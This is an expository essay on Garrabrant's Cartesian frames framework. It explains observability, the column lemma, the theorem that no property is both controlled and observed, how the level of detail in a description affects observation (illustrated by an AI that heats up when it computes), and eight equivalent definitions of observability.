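The agent has only one option, u, so a₀ and a₁ are both u, and u implements every conditional policy formed from them. This makes all sixteen subsets of W observable. Adding the row n gives the blind frame, where only two subsets are observable. Adding u↔r doesn't change which subsets are observable, but then adding u↔s makes rain and sun observable again. Gaining options can therefore reduce what an agent can observe, but the agent keeps all the control it had.

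*Knowledge is Freedom* gives a less artificial example. An agent faces a number from 1 to 4. Before it must act, it has time to work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. The agent can carry out every policy available to an agent that knows only whether the number is odd, and others too. Yet by the definition it doesn't know whether the number is odd. To know that, it would need to be able to carry out, for example, a policy that takes one action for 1, another for 3 and a third for both even numbers, which it can't do because that policy requires both pieces of information.

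### Every column lies on one side

The column lemma gives a quick way to rule out observability. If S is observable, every column of the table lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it.

Suppose instead that some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside. Since S is observable, there is an option a that implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁". If a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed.

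The smallest example has one column and two rows, with worlds w₀ and w₁. Let S be {w₁}. The policy "if the world is w₁, do what leads to w₀, and otherwise do what leads to w₁" has the same form as the sentence "this sentence is false". No row could implement it, even if the table were enlarged. *Knowledge is Freedom* uses the same construction to show that an agent with two or more available actions can't know which one it takes, because that knowledge would require it to be able to take action b in exactly the worlds where it takes action a.

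In both umbrella frames, the columns are {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. Only four of the sixteen subsets of W avoid splitting a column: the empty set, rain, sun and W. The informed agent observes all four. The property of having an umbrella, {ur, us}, splits both columns, so neither agent can observe it.

The blind frame shows that the converse of the lemma is false. Rain passes the test there, since the rain column lies inside {ur, nr} and the sun column outside it, but the blind agent can't observe rain. As Shah puts it, an observable property must be completely under the environment's control, but that isn't enough. The agent must also have the rows that respond to the property.

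A property can therefore fail to be observable for two reasons, and only one of them can be fixed by adding options. The blind agent merely lacks two rows. Now suppose that the informed agent acquires a machine that makes it rain in any weather, and can use it with an umbrella in hand. This adds the row ur, ur:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |
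| Machine | ur | ur |

The sun column now contains both rain and sun, so rain is no longer observable. Giving the agent more options won't make it observable again, because the column will still contain both. The agent can still adapt to what the weather would have been without the machine, but W has no property that records this.

The lemma also connects Garrabrant's definition to older work in game theory. Mailath and colleagues had shown how to define information sets on the reduced normal form. A year later, in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, the same three economists (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) described these sets as situations where players can make certain decisions "as if they knew" that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset of strategies. They asked when a game tree exists in which the player really does know this at the corresponding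 point, and gave an algorithm that finds such a tree whenever there is one. If the environment is the opponent, its strategies are the columns of the frame, and by the column lemma an observable property also picks out a subset of them. Both approaches therefore use a table to infer what a player knows from the player's ability to respond to such a subset. But an information set concerns only certain decisions, whereas Garrabrant's definition covers everything the agent does in the frame.

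### Why nothing is both observed and controlled

Two theorems follow quickly. The first is that no property is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one environment. If S is controllable, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed, with a cell in S and a cell outside it. By the lemma, S is therefore not observable.

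The condition about environments excludes frames with options but no environments, where everything is vacuously both controllable and observable. A week later, Garrabrant used one of the equivalent definitions of observability to show that such frames are the only exception. A frame with neither options nor environments is not an exception, because an agent without options controls nothing.

The other theorem weakens control to ensurability. If S is both ensurable and observable, it is inevitable, meaning that every world in the table belongs to S. Some row lies entirely in S because S is ensurable, so every column has at least one cell in S. Observability rules out columns with cells both inside and outside S, so every cell is in S. Conversely, if every world in the table belongs to S and the agent has at least one option, S is ensurable and observable. Any row ensures S, and a₀ implements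 "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" because the second case never comes up.

The rain machine illustrates this theorem. Its owner can ensure rain by switching it on, but can't prevent rain, because every outcome in the rain column includes rain. So the owner doesn't control rain, and the first theorem doesn't apply. But rain isn't inevitable, because the owner could leave the machine off on a sunny day. Since rain is ensurable and not inevitable, it can't be observable.

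Many properties are neither controlled nor observed. The sixteen subsets of W divide up as follows:

| | Controlled | Observed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind frame | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Informed frame | 4 | 4 | 8 |

For the informed agent, the eight sets in the last column are the four with one world and the four with three. For example, the agent can prevent {ur} by leaving the umbrella at home, but it can't ensure {ur}, since it might not rain. It can't observe {ur} either, because if it rains, whether that world comes about depends on the agent's own choice.

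### The bystander who sees everything

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* pushes the definitions to their extremes with two more frames over the same four worlds. In one, the agent is a powerless bystander with a single option, and the environment settles both the weather and the umbrella:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | ur | nr | us | ns |

In the other, the agent decides everything and the environment has one state:

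| | e |
|---|---|
| a₁ | ur |
| a₂ | nr |
| a₃ | us |
| a₄ | ns |

Each table is the transpose of the other. The bystander controls nothing, and it observes all sixteen properties because it has only one option to copy. The all-powerful agent controls fourteen properties, all except the empty set and W. It observes only the empty set and W, because its one column contains all four worlds and any other property would split that column.

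This seems backwards. One would expect an agent that can bring about any world to know what is going on, and one might call the bystander blind as well as powerless. The meteor frame has the same oddity on a smaller scale. Its agent can observe rain, sun, the meteor and all their combinations, eight properties in total. It counts as observing a meteor that strikes before its birth because all its options give the same result in that column.

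Garrabrant replies that the framework is about what choices an agent can make, so its closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. Observability is a closure property of the agent's set of options, not an act such as turning on the Weather Channel. An agent with only one option satisfies this property trivially, while an agent with enough power can make false whatever it is trying to condition on.

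He had already called the first half of this "weird" in *Knowledge is Freedom*, and a commenter there suggested fixing it by requiring that an agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge. The agent would need to have some policy under which it acts differently depending on how the fact turns out. An agent with only one possible action could not demonstrate any knowledge.

The repair doesn't carry over directly to frames, because the cells of a frame contain worlds, not actions. The bystander's single row contains different worlds inside and outside any property that distinguishes the columns, so the bystander would pass the repaired test. One could instead require that the agent's choice make a difference in at least one column inside S and at least one outside it. The bystander would then observe nothing, the informed agent would still observe rain, and nobody would observe a meteor that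 struck before their birth. But the rules for combining observations would fail. In the meteor frame, rain and sun would each be observable, but "rain or sun" would not, because the only column outside it is the meteor's, where the agent's choice makes no difference. The all-powerful agent would also observe no more than before, because its limitation comes from the column lemma.

A different commenter asked why one should define knowledge through choice when doing so is so complicated. Garrabrant answered that he was confused about decision theory and hoped a new vocabulary would help. He wanted to explain the intuition that if you know what you will do, you have already decided. He also doubted that a theory of belief could come before a theory of decision. He argued that if magic worked only for people who believed they could use it, you should believe you can because of the consequences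 of believing it. The commenter objected that if the world can reward or punish you for your internal state, it can defeat any decision theory by punishing you for using it. Garrabrant gave further reasons, including that an agent has to decide what to think about, and the commenter found that one strong.

On this view, the definition was meant to make observation and control conflict. Emmy, the embedded agent, ran into trouble when she knew herself well enough to be certain that she wouldn't take some action. In a frame, she can't observe what she does if she controls it, so she doesn't have this kind of self-knowledge while her options are still open. But the theory takes her freedom to choose for granted. *Knowledge is Freedom* concedes that it is "annoying" to tie knowledge to something as confusing as free will.

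The definition also leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by "observe". Someone who observes rain in the usual sense finds out that it is raining, at some moment and by some means such as eyesight, and believes it afterwards. A frame doesn't represent the moment, the means or the belief. The bystander frame fits both a paralysed patient watching the rain through a window and a stone on the windowsill, though only the patient has observed the rain in the ordinary sense. People can also observe things they control, such as an umbrella in their own hand, but the first theorem rules this out. The definition keeps the practical side of observing, which is that a person who has seen the rain can act on it.

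### What comes before and what comes after

The theorem allows for feedback, as when a helmsman both watches and controls a ship's heading, because the worlds in W can be whole histories. The heading at noon and the heading at five past noon are then different properties. At noon the helmsman can respond to the current heading but cannot change it, and can change the later heading but cannot yet respond to it, so no single property is both observed and controlled.

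*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes this as a hint that frames contain something like an arrow of time, in which the facts an agent can observe come "before" the facts it controls.

"Before" refers to what is already settled as far as the agent's choice goes. For most everyday facts, this coincides with what has already happened, but it can differ from clock order. If the informed agent has a perfect forecast, it can observe rain that will fall hours after it picks up its umbrella. The bystander can also observe how the whole history ends.

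A single frame also divides time into only one before and one after. In Garrabrant's example, the options cover everything an agent does in a calendar year, so its observables are only the facts it can act on from the start of the year. If the agent hears a weather report on 2 January, the report isn't observable in the year-long frame, because the agent's actions on 1 January can't depend on it. The report might well be observable in a frame for the rest of the year, with the choices of 1 January already made. Garrabrant's formal treatment of time, in the last of the twelve posts, relates such frames to one another.

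## Why what is observable depends on how finely the world is described

The informed agent in the umbrella example can observe rain, but the four worlds in its table record only the weather and the umbrella, not whether the agent looked out of the window first. A more detailed set of worlds could include such facts, and adding them can change what the agent observes. Garrabrant showed this in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), the fifth of his posts, which compares frames that describe one situation at different levels of detail.

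### Replacing the entries of a table

Let W be a detailed set of worlds and V a coarser one. Let p be a function that sends each world in W to its description in V, and suppose that every world in V describes at least one world in W. Applying p to every entry in the table of a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W gives a frame over V, written p°(C). The new frame has the same rows and columns, and its entry for a and e is p(a · e).

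Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. If it asks and there is chocolate, it gets chocolate. Otherwise, it gets whatever fruit is available.

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges, chocolate | Apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose we care only about how much the agent enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. Then p sends both fruits to 2 and chocolate to 3:

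| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges, chocolate | Apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now duplicates, as are the last two, so the frame is equivalent to one with only two columns. Coarsening can create duplicates but can't remove them. Frames that are biextensionally equivalent over W therefore remain so over V, and frames that aren't equivalent over W may become equivalent over V.

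The same paper mentions a problem that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, raised about "small worlds", the simplified decision problems that people can think through. He asked what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in a larger, more detailed one. A similar question arises for frames, even before anyone ranks the acts. If an agent can control or observe something according to a coarse table, can it still do so according to a detailed one?

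### What survives the change

We can compare the two levels only on properties that both can express. A subset S of W matches a subset T of V if a world w is in S exactly when p(w) is in T. In the snack example, {orange, apple} matches {2}. The property {apple} matches no subset of V, because p sends apples and oranges to the same number.

For matching properties, control is the same at both levels. A row of the detailed table lies wholly inside S exactly when the corresponding row of the coarse table lies wholly inside T, and likewise for rows wholly outside. So S is ensurable in C exactly when T is ensurable in p°(C), and the same holds for preventable and controllable. The snack agent can ensure both {orange, apple} and {2} by not asking. It can't prevent either, since there may be no chocolate.

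Observability passes from the detailed level to the coarse one. To prove this, suppose that S is observable in C and matches T, and take any two options a₀ and a₁. Some option a implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" in the detailed frame. For every column e,

- if p(a · e) is in T, then a · e is in S, so a · e = a₀ · e, and therefore p(a · e) = p(a₀ · e);
- if p(a · e) is outside T, then a · e is outside S, so a · e = a₁ · e, and therefore p(a · e) = p(a₁ · e).

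The same option a therefore implements "if T then a₀, otherwise a₁" in the coarse frame.

The proof relies on equal worlds having equal images under p. Reversing it would require worlds with equal images to be equal, which is false whenever p maps two different worlds to the same image.

If an agent can't observe something when the world is described coarsely, it therefore can't observe it under a finer description either, as long as it has the same options and faces the same environments. For example, the blind agent can't observe rain in a table with four worlds, so it can't observe rain in any more detailed set of worlds. But an agent that can observe something under a coarse description may not be able to observe it under a finer one.

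### The machine that heats up when it computes

Garrabrant's counterexample is an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The environment has two states, prime and nonprime. Working out the answer takes a lot of energy and makes the machine hot. The AI can also answer without working it out and stay cold, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer.

Three letters describe each world. The first is P if the number is prime and N if it isn't, the second is A for an accurate answer and I for an inaccurate one, and the third is H if the machine is hot and C if it is cold. This gives eight worlds: PAH, PAC, PIH, PIC, NAH, NAC, NIH and NIC. The six strategies produce this table:

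| | Prime | Nonprime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| Say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| Say "nonprime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| Waste energy, say "nonprime" | PIH | NAH |

Now let p delete the third letter. Four coarse worlds remain, PA, PI, NA and NI, and the two strategies that waste energy become duplicates of the two that don't think. Merging them leaves four rows:

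| | Prime | Nonprime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | PA | NA |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | PI | NI |
| Say "prime" | PA | NI |
| Say "nonprime" | PI | NA |

This is the informed umbrella frame with new labels. Primes replace rain, and saying "prime" replaces carrying the umbrella. The machine has a row for every combination of entries from the two columns, so it can observe whether the number is prime, just as the informed agent can observe whether it rains.

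When the description includes heat again, the machine can't observe whether the number is prime. To observe it, the machine would need a strategy that carries out the policy "if the number is prime, do what you would do by saying 'prime' without thinking, and otherwise do what you would do by saying 'nonprime' without thinking". That strategy's row would have PAC in the prime column and NAC in the nonprime column, meaning that the machine answers correctly in both cases and stays cold. No strategy has this row. The closest the machine can come is to compute the answer, which gives PAH and NAH.

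Each column contains four different worlds, so observing primality would take all 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, but the machine has only six. Besides that row, it lacks the row PIC, NIC, in which it is always wrong without effort, and all eight rows in which it is hot in one case and cold in the other.

The machine necessarily has the same control at both levels. Whether or not the worlds record heat, it can ensure that its answer is correct and can ensure that it is incorrect. The column lemma also gives the same result at both levels, because a column that is mixed at one level is mixed at the other. Adding detail therefore can't make a column mixed, so it can remove an observation only by making rows go missing.

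### Which details matter

Garrabrant explains the result by the requirement that, wherever the condition holds, an agent that acts on it be "indistinguishable" from one that simply follows a₀. If the number is prime, a machine that worked this out and one that output "prime" without checking give the same answer but differ internally. They are indistinguishable only in the coarse description, which leaves out that difference.

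Recording heat in the worlds does not by itself make primality unobservable. If we delete the two strategies that stay cold, as if the machine had committed to using the energy whatever it answers, the four remaining rows pair each of PAH and PIH with each of NAH and NIH, so primality is observable. It stops being observable when the two cold strategies are added back, because the machine could then answer without computing, and a correct computation always produces heat that answering without computing would not.

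There is only one way to forget heat, but there are many ways to fill it in when going from the coarse table back to a detailed one, since each coarse world has a hot version and a cold version. In Garrabrant's construction, the environment picks a rule that assigns one detailed world to each coarse world. Forgetting the detail again returns the original coarse frame, up to duplicate columns. Here there are 2⁴ = 16 rules, and the new table has eight columns after merging duplicates.

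Primality is still observable in this new table, where the machine's temperature may depend on the number, the answer and luck, but no longer on whether the machine did any thinking. If two strategies lead to the same coarse world in some column, the environment's rule also gives them the same temperature, so the option that implemented a conditional policy before still does. Extra detail of this kind preserves observability, but detail that depends on how the agent arrived at what it did can remove it.

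At the other extreme, suppose that the worlds record everything about the agent, so that two different options never lead to the same world in the same column. If S is observable and some column lies inside S, an option that implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" must lead to the same world as a₀ in that column, so it must be a₀. If another column lies outside S, the same option must also be a₁, which is impossible when a₀ and a₁ differ. So an agent with at least two options can observe only properties that hold in every world in its table or in none of them.

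### A fault in the definition, or a fact about observers

This can seem like a fault, because what an agent can find out seems to depend only on the agent and the number. The machine computes whether the number is prime and answers correctly, and it would do so whether or not the model included a thermometer. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) draws a related distinction between an agent's intrinsic view, which provides the basis for its control, and an external observer's view, and notes that the two can differ greatly. Under Garrabrant's definition, what the machine observes depends on a detail that only the external observer cares about.

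This objection is harder to dismiss when the world is described in complete physical detail. For an agent made of physical parts, the differences between its options are physical, so a complete description would presumably record them. The definition would then imply that no agent with a choice ever observes anything that could have been otherwise, which is a strange result of adding detail to a description.

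The case for the other reading is that no strategy lets this machine give the right answer in both cases and stay cold, and a table that leaves out heat hides that limitation. Suppose someone pays the machine 10 for a correct answer and charges it 3 for getting hot. Computing the answer earns 7 in both columns. Saying "prime" without computing earns 10 if the number is prime and nothing if it isn't. If we used the coarse table and forgot the charge, we would wrongly expect some strategy to earn 10 in both columns.

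On this reading, a property is observable if the agent can respond to it and the description records no change from finding it out. Observers outside the world, like Alexei at his video game, cause no such change, because the game doesn't include what happens in their heads. An observer inside the world has to change to find something out, and a sufficiently detailed description will record that change. Fields (2014) complains more generally, in *Building the Observer into the System*, that the sciences often give observers a "god's eye" perspective even though human beings are fully embedded in the world they observe. The missing row is a small, exact example of what that perspective leaves out.

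I think the second reading gets the mathematics right, while the first is right about the word "observe".

The definition of observation takes side effects such as waste heat into account, but not their size. One unit of waste heat rules out an observation as completely as a burnt-out processor would, whereas people usually want to know whether the agent can find something out with side effects they can accept. Still, a definition that ignored side effects would mislead anyone who had to plan around the heat.

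One has to choose a level of description before asking what an agent observes, and nothing in the frame determines the choice. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant hoped to separate the features of agency that depend strongly on how one divides up the world from those that don't. For properties that both levels can express, observation depends strongly on this choice, while control doesn't. He later wondered whether observing more under a coarser description might be the same as learning something at a later time, though a 2021 argument about this same machine suggests that it isn't.

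## November 2020: eight equivalent definitions of observability

Defining observation by conditional policies gives a test that is easy to check on a small table, but it leaves unclear why extra rows should count as observing anything. Near the end of his series, in November 2020, Garrabrant gave eight definitions of observability and argued that they are equivalent. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the main definitions in the series, presents them together. Two restate the idea of conditional policies. The other six describe the structure of the whole frame, and these suggest what an agent is doing when it observes.

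All eight definitions describe observing a partition instead of a single property. Let W be a non-empty set of worlds, let V = {S₁, …, Sₙ} be a partition of W into finitely many parts, and let v(w) be the part that contains the world w. A yes-or-no question about a property S corresponds to the partition of W into S and its complement. An agent can observe this partition exactly when it can observe S, because an agent that can observe S can also observe its complement.

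### One option for every assignment

The first two definitions are these:

- The agent observes V if it observes every part of V.
- The agent observes V if, for every function f from V to A, there is an option a in A such that a · e = f(v(a · e)) · e for every e in E.

In a given column, a produces a world, that world belongs to a part, and f assigns an option to that part. The equation requires that option to produce the same world in that column.

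For the informed agent and the weather partition, the assignments are the same sixteen pairs of options used earlier to check that it can observe rain. Each of its four options carries out four of them. If snow were a third kind of weather, an agent that could tell all three apart would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options and 8³ = 512 assignments to carry out.

The two definitions are equivalent because conditional policies can be nested. Suppose f assigns a₁, a₂ and a₃ to three parts S₁, S₂ and S₃. If every part is observable, some option b implements "if S₂ then a₂, otherwise a₃", and some option c implements "if S₁ then a₁, otherwise b". In a column where c leads to S₁, c has the same outcome as a₁. In any other column, c has the same outcome as b, which is the outcome of a₂ if the world is in S₂ and of a₃ if it is in S₃. Partitions with more parts need more nesting. For the converse, let f assign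 a₀ to one part and a₁ to all the others. The option that carries out f then implements the conditional policy for that part.

Under these definitions, observing V means being able to follow any list of instructions with one entry for each part of V.

### Letting the environment choose the game

The next pair uses the product, in which the environment chooses which of several games to play and the agent has a plan for each. Garrabrant had already given a version for single properties on 29 October, in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. For partitions, the definitions are:

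- The agent observes V if C is equivalent to a product C₁ & … & Cₙ in which every world in the table of Cᵢ belongs to Sᵢ.
- The agent observes V if C is equivalent to the product of the frames one gets from C by assuming S₁, assuming S₂, and so on up to Sₙ.

Assuming S means keeping only the columns that lie wholly inside S. The first definition requires only that suitable frames exist. The second constructs them from C, so one can use it as a test. The remaining two pairs have the same form.

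Assuming rain in the blind frame leaves a rain game with the rows ur and nr, and assuming sun leaves a sun game with the rows us and ns. As in the earlier example, the product of these two games is the informed frame. If the blind agent could observe the weather, the product would be the blind frame. The product has two more rows than the blind frame, and the agent can't observe the weather without them.

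Assuming rain in the informed frame leaves four rows, ur, nr, ur and nr, and assuming sun leaves us, ns, ns and us. The product has 16 rows, one for each assignment above. Only four are distinct, and they are the rows of the informed frame, so the informed frame passes.

Suppose that the agent can carry out every conditional policy, that is, every assignment of options to parts. By the column lemma, each column lies inside a single part, so assuming the parts in turn sorts the columns into n piles without losing any. A row (a₁, …, aₙ) of the product has a₁'s entries in the first pile, a₂'s in the second, and so on, which are the same entries as those of the option that carries out the assignment of a₁ to S₁, a₂ to S₂ and so on. Conversely, every original row a appears in the product as (a, …, a). The two tables therefore have the same distinct rows, so C passes the explicit test. Any frame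 that passes this test also meets the general definition.

If each factor of a product lies in one part, then each part is observable on its own. Take two rows of the product, (a₁, …, aₙ) and (b₁, …, bₙ). The row (a₁, b₂, …, bₙ) implements "if S₁ then the first row, otherwise the second", so S₁ is observable. The same argument works for the other parts.

Under these two definitions, an agent that observes the weather plays one of two separate games and knows which one it is in before it moves. The rain game contains no sunny worlds, so when the agent observes rain, we treat the worlds without rain as if they did not exist. Garrabrant calls this view "updateful".

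### A team with one member for each part

Garrabrant preferred a third pair, which he described as "updateless". It treats the agent as a team in which one member handles rain and another handles sun. The tensor operation forms the team.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. An option in their tensor, C ⊗ D, is a pair (a, b) with one option from each agent. A column is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that

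b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b) for every a in A and b in B.

Each agent is part of the other's environment. The function h maps what D's agent does to the column of C that C's agent faces, and g maps what C's agent does to the column of D that D's agent faces. The equation requires both agents to end up in the same world, which is the entry in the table of C ⊗ D.

The blind frame and its dual, in which the weather takes the agent's place, make a small example. There are four possible functions g and four possible functions h. Of the 16 pairs, only one satisfies the equation, because a world records both the umbrella and the weather. The two sides agree on it only if g and h report each side's choice correctly to the other. The team's table therefore has a single column:

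| | Only column |
|---|---|
| u, r | ur |
| u, s | us |
| n, r | nr |
| n, s | ns |

Together, the person and the weather form the all-powerful agent, which decides everything. In the 2021 paper for philosophers, Garrabrant and two co-authors say that one aim of the framework is to study how agents' actions combine when they work together.

Assuming S can also be described as forming a team. In the frame 1_S, the agent is a bystander with one option, and the environment picks any world in S. The tensor of 1_S with C is C with S assumed. For the blind frame and rain, the bystander's table contains only ur and nr. The bystander and the umbrella-carrier can't agree on a sunny world, because the bystander's table has none, so only the rain column remains. Garrabrant describes the bystander as powerless but holding a promise that S will happen, and the team inherits that promise.

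The definitions need one more notion. An agent is powerless outside S if, whenever one of its options leads to a world outside S in some column, all its options lead to that same world in that column. In other words, every column in which the agent's choice makes a difference lies wholly inside S. The agent in the meteor frame, for instance, is powerless outside the set of worlds without a meteor, because all its rows contain m in the meteor column. The third pair of definitions is then:

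- The agent observes V if C is equivalent to a tensor C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ in which the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ.
- The agent observes V if C is equivalent to the tensor of the frames C₁, …, Cₙ that one builds as follows. For each i, assume Sᵢ in C, then add one constant column for each world outside Sᵢ that occurs in C's table.

For the informed frame, with duplicates merged, the second definition gives a member who handles rain:

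| Rain member | r | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | ur | us | ns |
| Leave it | nr | us | ns |

It also gives a member who handles sun:

| Sun member | s | ur | nr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | us | ur | nr |
| Leave it | ns | ur | nr |

The rain member has two sunny columns because whether somebody takes the umbrella on a sunny day is, for this member, a fact about the outside world. Garrabrant describes the part of the agent that decides what to do when it is sunny as a process external to this member.

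To form the team, we need every pair of functions g and h that keeps the members in the same world. There are nine candidates for each function, hence 81 pairs. Suppose that for some choice by the sun member, the rain member faces column r. Then the world is ur if the rain member takes the umbrella and nr if not. The sun member must face the matching constant column in each case, so g is fixed. The sun member's choice makes no difference in those columns, so the rain member faces r whatever the sun member does. This gives one column of the team's table. By symmetry, there is one more in which the sun member always faces s. Nothing else is possible, because the rain member would then be in a sunny world and the sun member in a rainy one. Two of the 81 pairs survive:

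| Rain member, sun member | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take, take | ur | us |
| Take, leave | ur | ns |
| Leave, take | nr | us |
| Leave, leave | nr | ns |

This is the informed frame again, so it passes the test. The blind frame yields the same two members and the same team, so it fails.

The proof that teams of this kind can observe is a matter of swapping members. Let the first member be powerless outside S₁, and treat the rest of the team as one agent. The others are powerless outside S₂, S₃ and so on, none of which overlaps S₁, so together they are powerless inside S₁. Now take two team options, (a, b) and (a′, b′), where a and a′ belong to the first member. The mixed option (a, b′) implements "if S₁ then (a, b), otherwise (a′, b′)":

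- If (a, b′) leads to a world in S₁, the others have no influence there, so replacing b′ with b leads to the same world.
- If (a, b′) leads to a world outside S₁, the first member has no influence there, so replacing a with a′ leads to the same world.

Going the other way, from the product to the team, takes the most work, because the tensor doesn't generally distribute over the product as multiplication distributes over addition. Garrabrant listed all the columns of the team's table, much as in the umbrella example, to show that the tensor and product do match in the case he needed. With three or more parts, the world can also fall in a part that neither of two given members handles, in which case both face the same constant column.

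When this agent observes rain, it becomes the member whose choices matter only if it rains. The sunny worlds stay in that member's table, but its choice has no effect on them. In the product, each factor instead comes with a guarantee that the world will lie in its part. Garrabrant also notes that the product's factors come from removing columns, so they represent the same agent in a smaller environment, while the team's members are parts of the agent, with the other parts moved into the environment.

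Since the two pairs are equivalent, an agent can observe the same things under both views, as long as the observation is exact and the partition is finite. Garrabrant preferred the team view because it works better for approximate observation, where the two views differ.

### Handing the choice over and taking it back

The last pair moves a choice between the agent and its environment. Internalising V groups the columns so that two columns are in the same group if each option leads to the same part of V in both. The agent now chooses a group as well as one of its old options, and the environment chooses only a plan that specifies one column from each group.

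Externalising V does the same with the rows. Two options belong to the same group if they lead to the same part of V in every column. The environment now chooses a group as well as a column, and the agent chooses a plan that names one option from each group.

The blind frame illustrates both operations. Suppose first that we externalise the umbrella partition. The options u and n lead to different parts, so each forms its own group. Each group has only one member to name, so the agent has only one plan. The environment has 2 × 2 = 4 columns. The result is the bystander frame, whose single row contains ur, us, nr and ns.

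Internalising the weather partition has the opposite effect and produces the all-powerful agent's frame again. Each column is its own group, so the environment has one plan left, and the agent chooses both the weather and the umbrella.

If we externalise the weather, the rows ur and nr form a rain group and the rows us and ns form a sun group. The environment chooses the group, and the agent plans ahead by picking one row from each, in one of 2 × 2 = 4 ways. For instance, picking ur for rain and ns for sun gives the row u↔r. The result is the informed frame. The blind agent gave up nothing when it took control of the weather, but after returning that control it can still plan around the weather.

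The definitions are:

- The agent observes V if C is equivalent to the result of internalising and then externalising V in some frame.
- The agent observes V if internalising and then externalising V in C itself gives a frame equivalent to C.

Both include an exception for frames whose agent has no options, which count as observing every V. They need it because externalising always leaves the agent with at least one option, since even when there are no groups there is still one plan, the empty one.

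The informed frame passes. Internalising the weather gives eight rows, one for each combination of an option and a kind of weather, but each of the four worlds appears twice. Merging the duplicates leaves the all-powerful agent's frame, and externalising the weather then gives back the informed frame. The blind frame fails because the same steps turn it into the informed frame.

This pair agrees with the product because of how both relate to the sum, in which the agent chooses the game. Suppose C is a product of frames that each lie in one part of V, and every part occurs in the table. Then internalising V turns the product into the sum of the same frames, and externalising V turns the sum back into the product. In the umbrella example, internalising the weather turns the product of the rain game and the sun game into their sum. Conversely, after internalising V in any frame, each row lies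 inside one part. Sorting the rows by part gives one game for each part, and externalising V makes a product of these games.

In Garrabrant's explanation, an agent that internalises V can combine its choice of a part with its other choices in any way. When it then externalises V, it loses control of the part but can still make its other choices depend on it. On this account, the agent observes V if internalising and then externalising V leaves it no better at responding to V than it already was.

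The explicit tests can fail in different ways. The rain machine gives the informed agent a sun column that contains both rain and sun, so one loses that column whether one assumes rain or sun. The product test therefore returns a table with no sunny worlds, and so does the team test. Internalising and externalising gives the informed frame. For the weather partition, the five umbrella frames come out as follows:

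| Frame | Product test or team test returns | Internalising, then externalising returns | Observes the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The same frame | The same frame | Yes |
| Bystander | The same frame | The same frame | Yes |
| Blind | The informed frame | The informed frame | No |
| Informed, with rain machine | The rain column only | The informed frame | No |
| All-powerful | No columns | The informed frame | No |

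The tests give the same answer about which agents observe the weather, but their results can differ for an agent that doesn't. In the product and team tests, an agent that lacks rows gets extra ones, while an agent that can interfere with the condition it is trying to observe loses columns.

The internalising step is needed because externalising V does not by itself make V observable. A reader of Garrabrant's post on these operations suggested that it must, since the environment then determines V and the agent plans around it. Garrabrant replied with the blind frame as a counterexample. Its agent has no influence on the weather, so u and n belong to the same group, and externalising the weather changes nothing. The environment already chose the weather, and the agent still can't respond to it.

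Garrabrant still found this condition interesting. It is weaker than observability, and he thought it might fit philosophical intuition better. The umbrella frames partly support this. The blind agent meets the weaker condition for its own umbrella, because externalising the umbrella in the blind frame gives the bystander, who observes everything. It does not meet the condition for the weather. The all-powerful agent does, because externalising the weather gives the informed frame. This is closer to how people talk, since somebody who sets the weather and then picks an umbrella to suit it surely knows what the weather is.

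The weaker condition would cost the theory its theorem that nothing is both controlled and observed, however, because the blind agent controls its umbrella.

### The gaps in the proof

Ramana Kumar, who had already disproved Garrabrant's claim about control in sums, worked through the proof of equivalence in early 2021 and commented on several gaps in it. The equivalence still held, except in one case involving an empty frame.

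The most serious gap was in the step from the product to the team, where Garrabrant had to list every column of the team's table. In the umbrella example, he needed to show that if the rain member faces column r for one choice by the sun member, it faces r for all of them. His argument assumed that the entry in column r does not depend on what the rain member does. This is true of the constant columns but not of r, the only column where the rain member's choice affects the entry.

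The conclusion can fail if the table has duplicate columns. Suppose it has two rain columns, for light and heavy rain, and W doesn't distinguish them. The rain member could then face light rain if the sun member would take an umbrella on a sunny day, and heavy rain if not. There are four ways to assign the two rain columns to the sun member's two choices, so the team has four rain columns where the published proof had listed two. But all four have the same entries.

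Kumar repaired the step with an idea from a conversation with Rohin Shah, which is to merge the duplicates first. This is harmless because the theorem is only about equivalence. For any two choices by the sun member, the rain member must face columns that agree in every row. With duplicates merged, these must be the same column.

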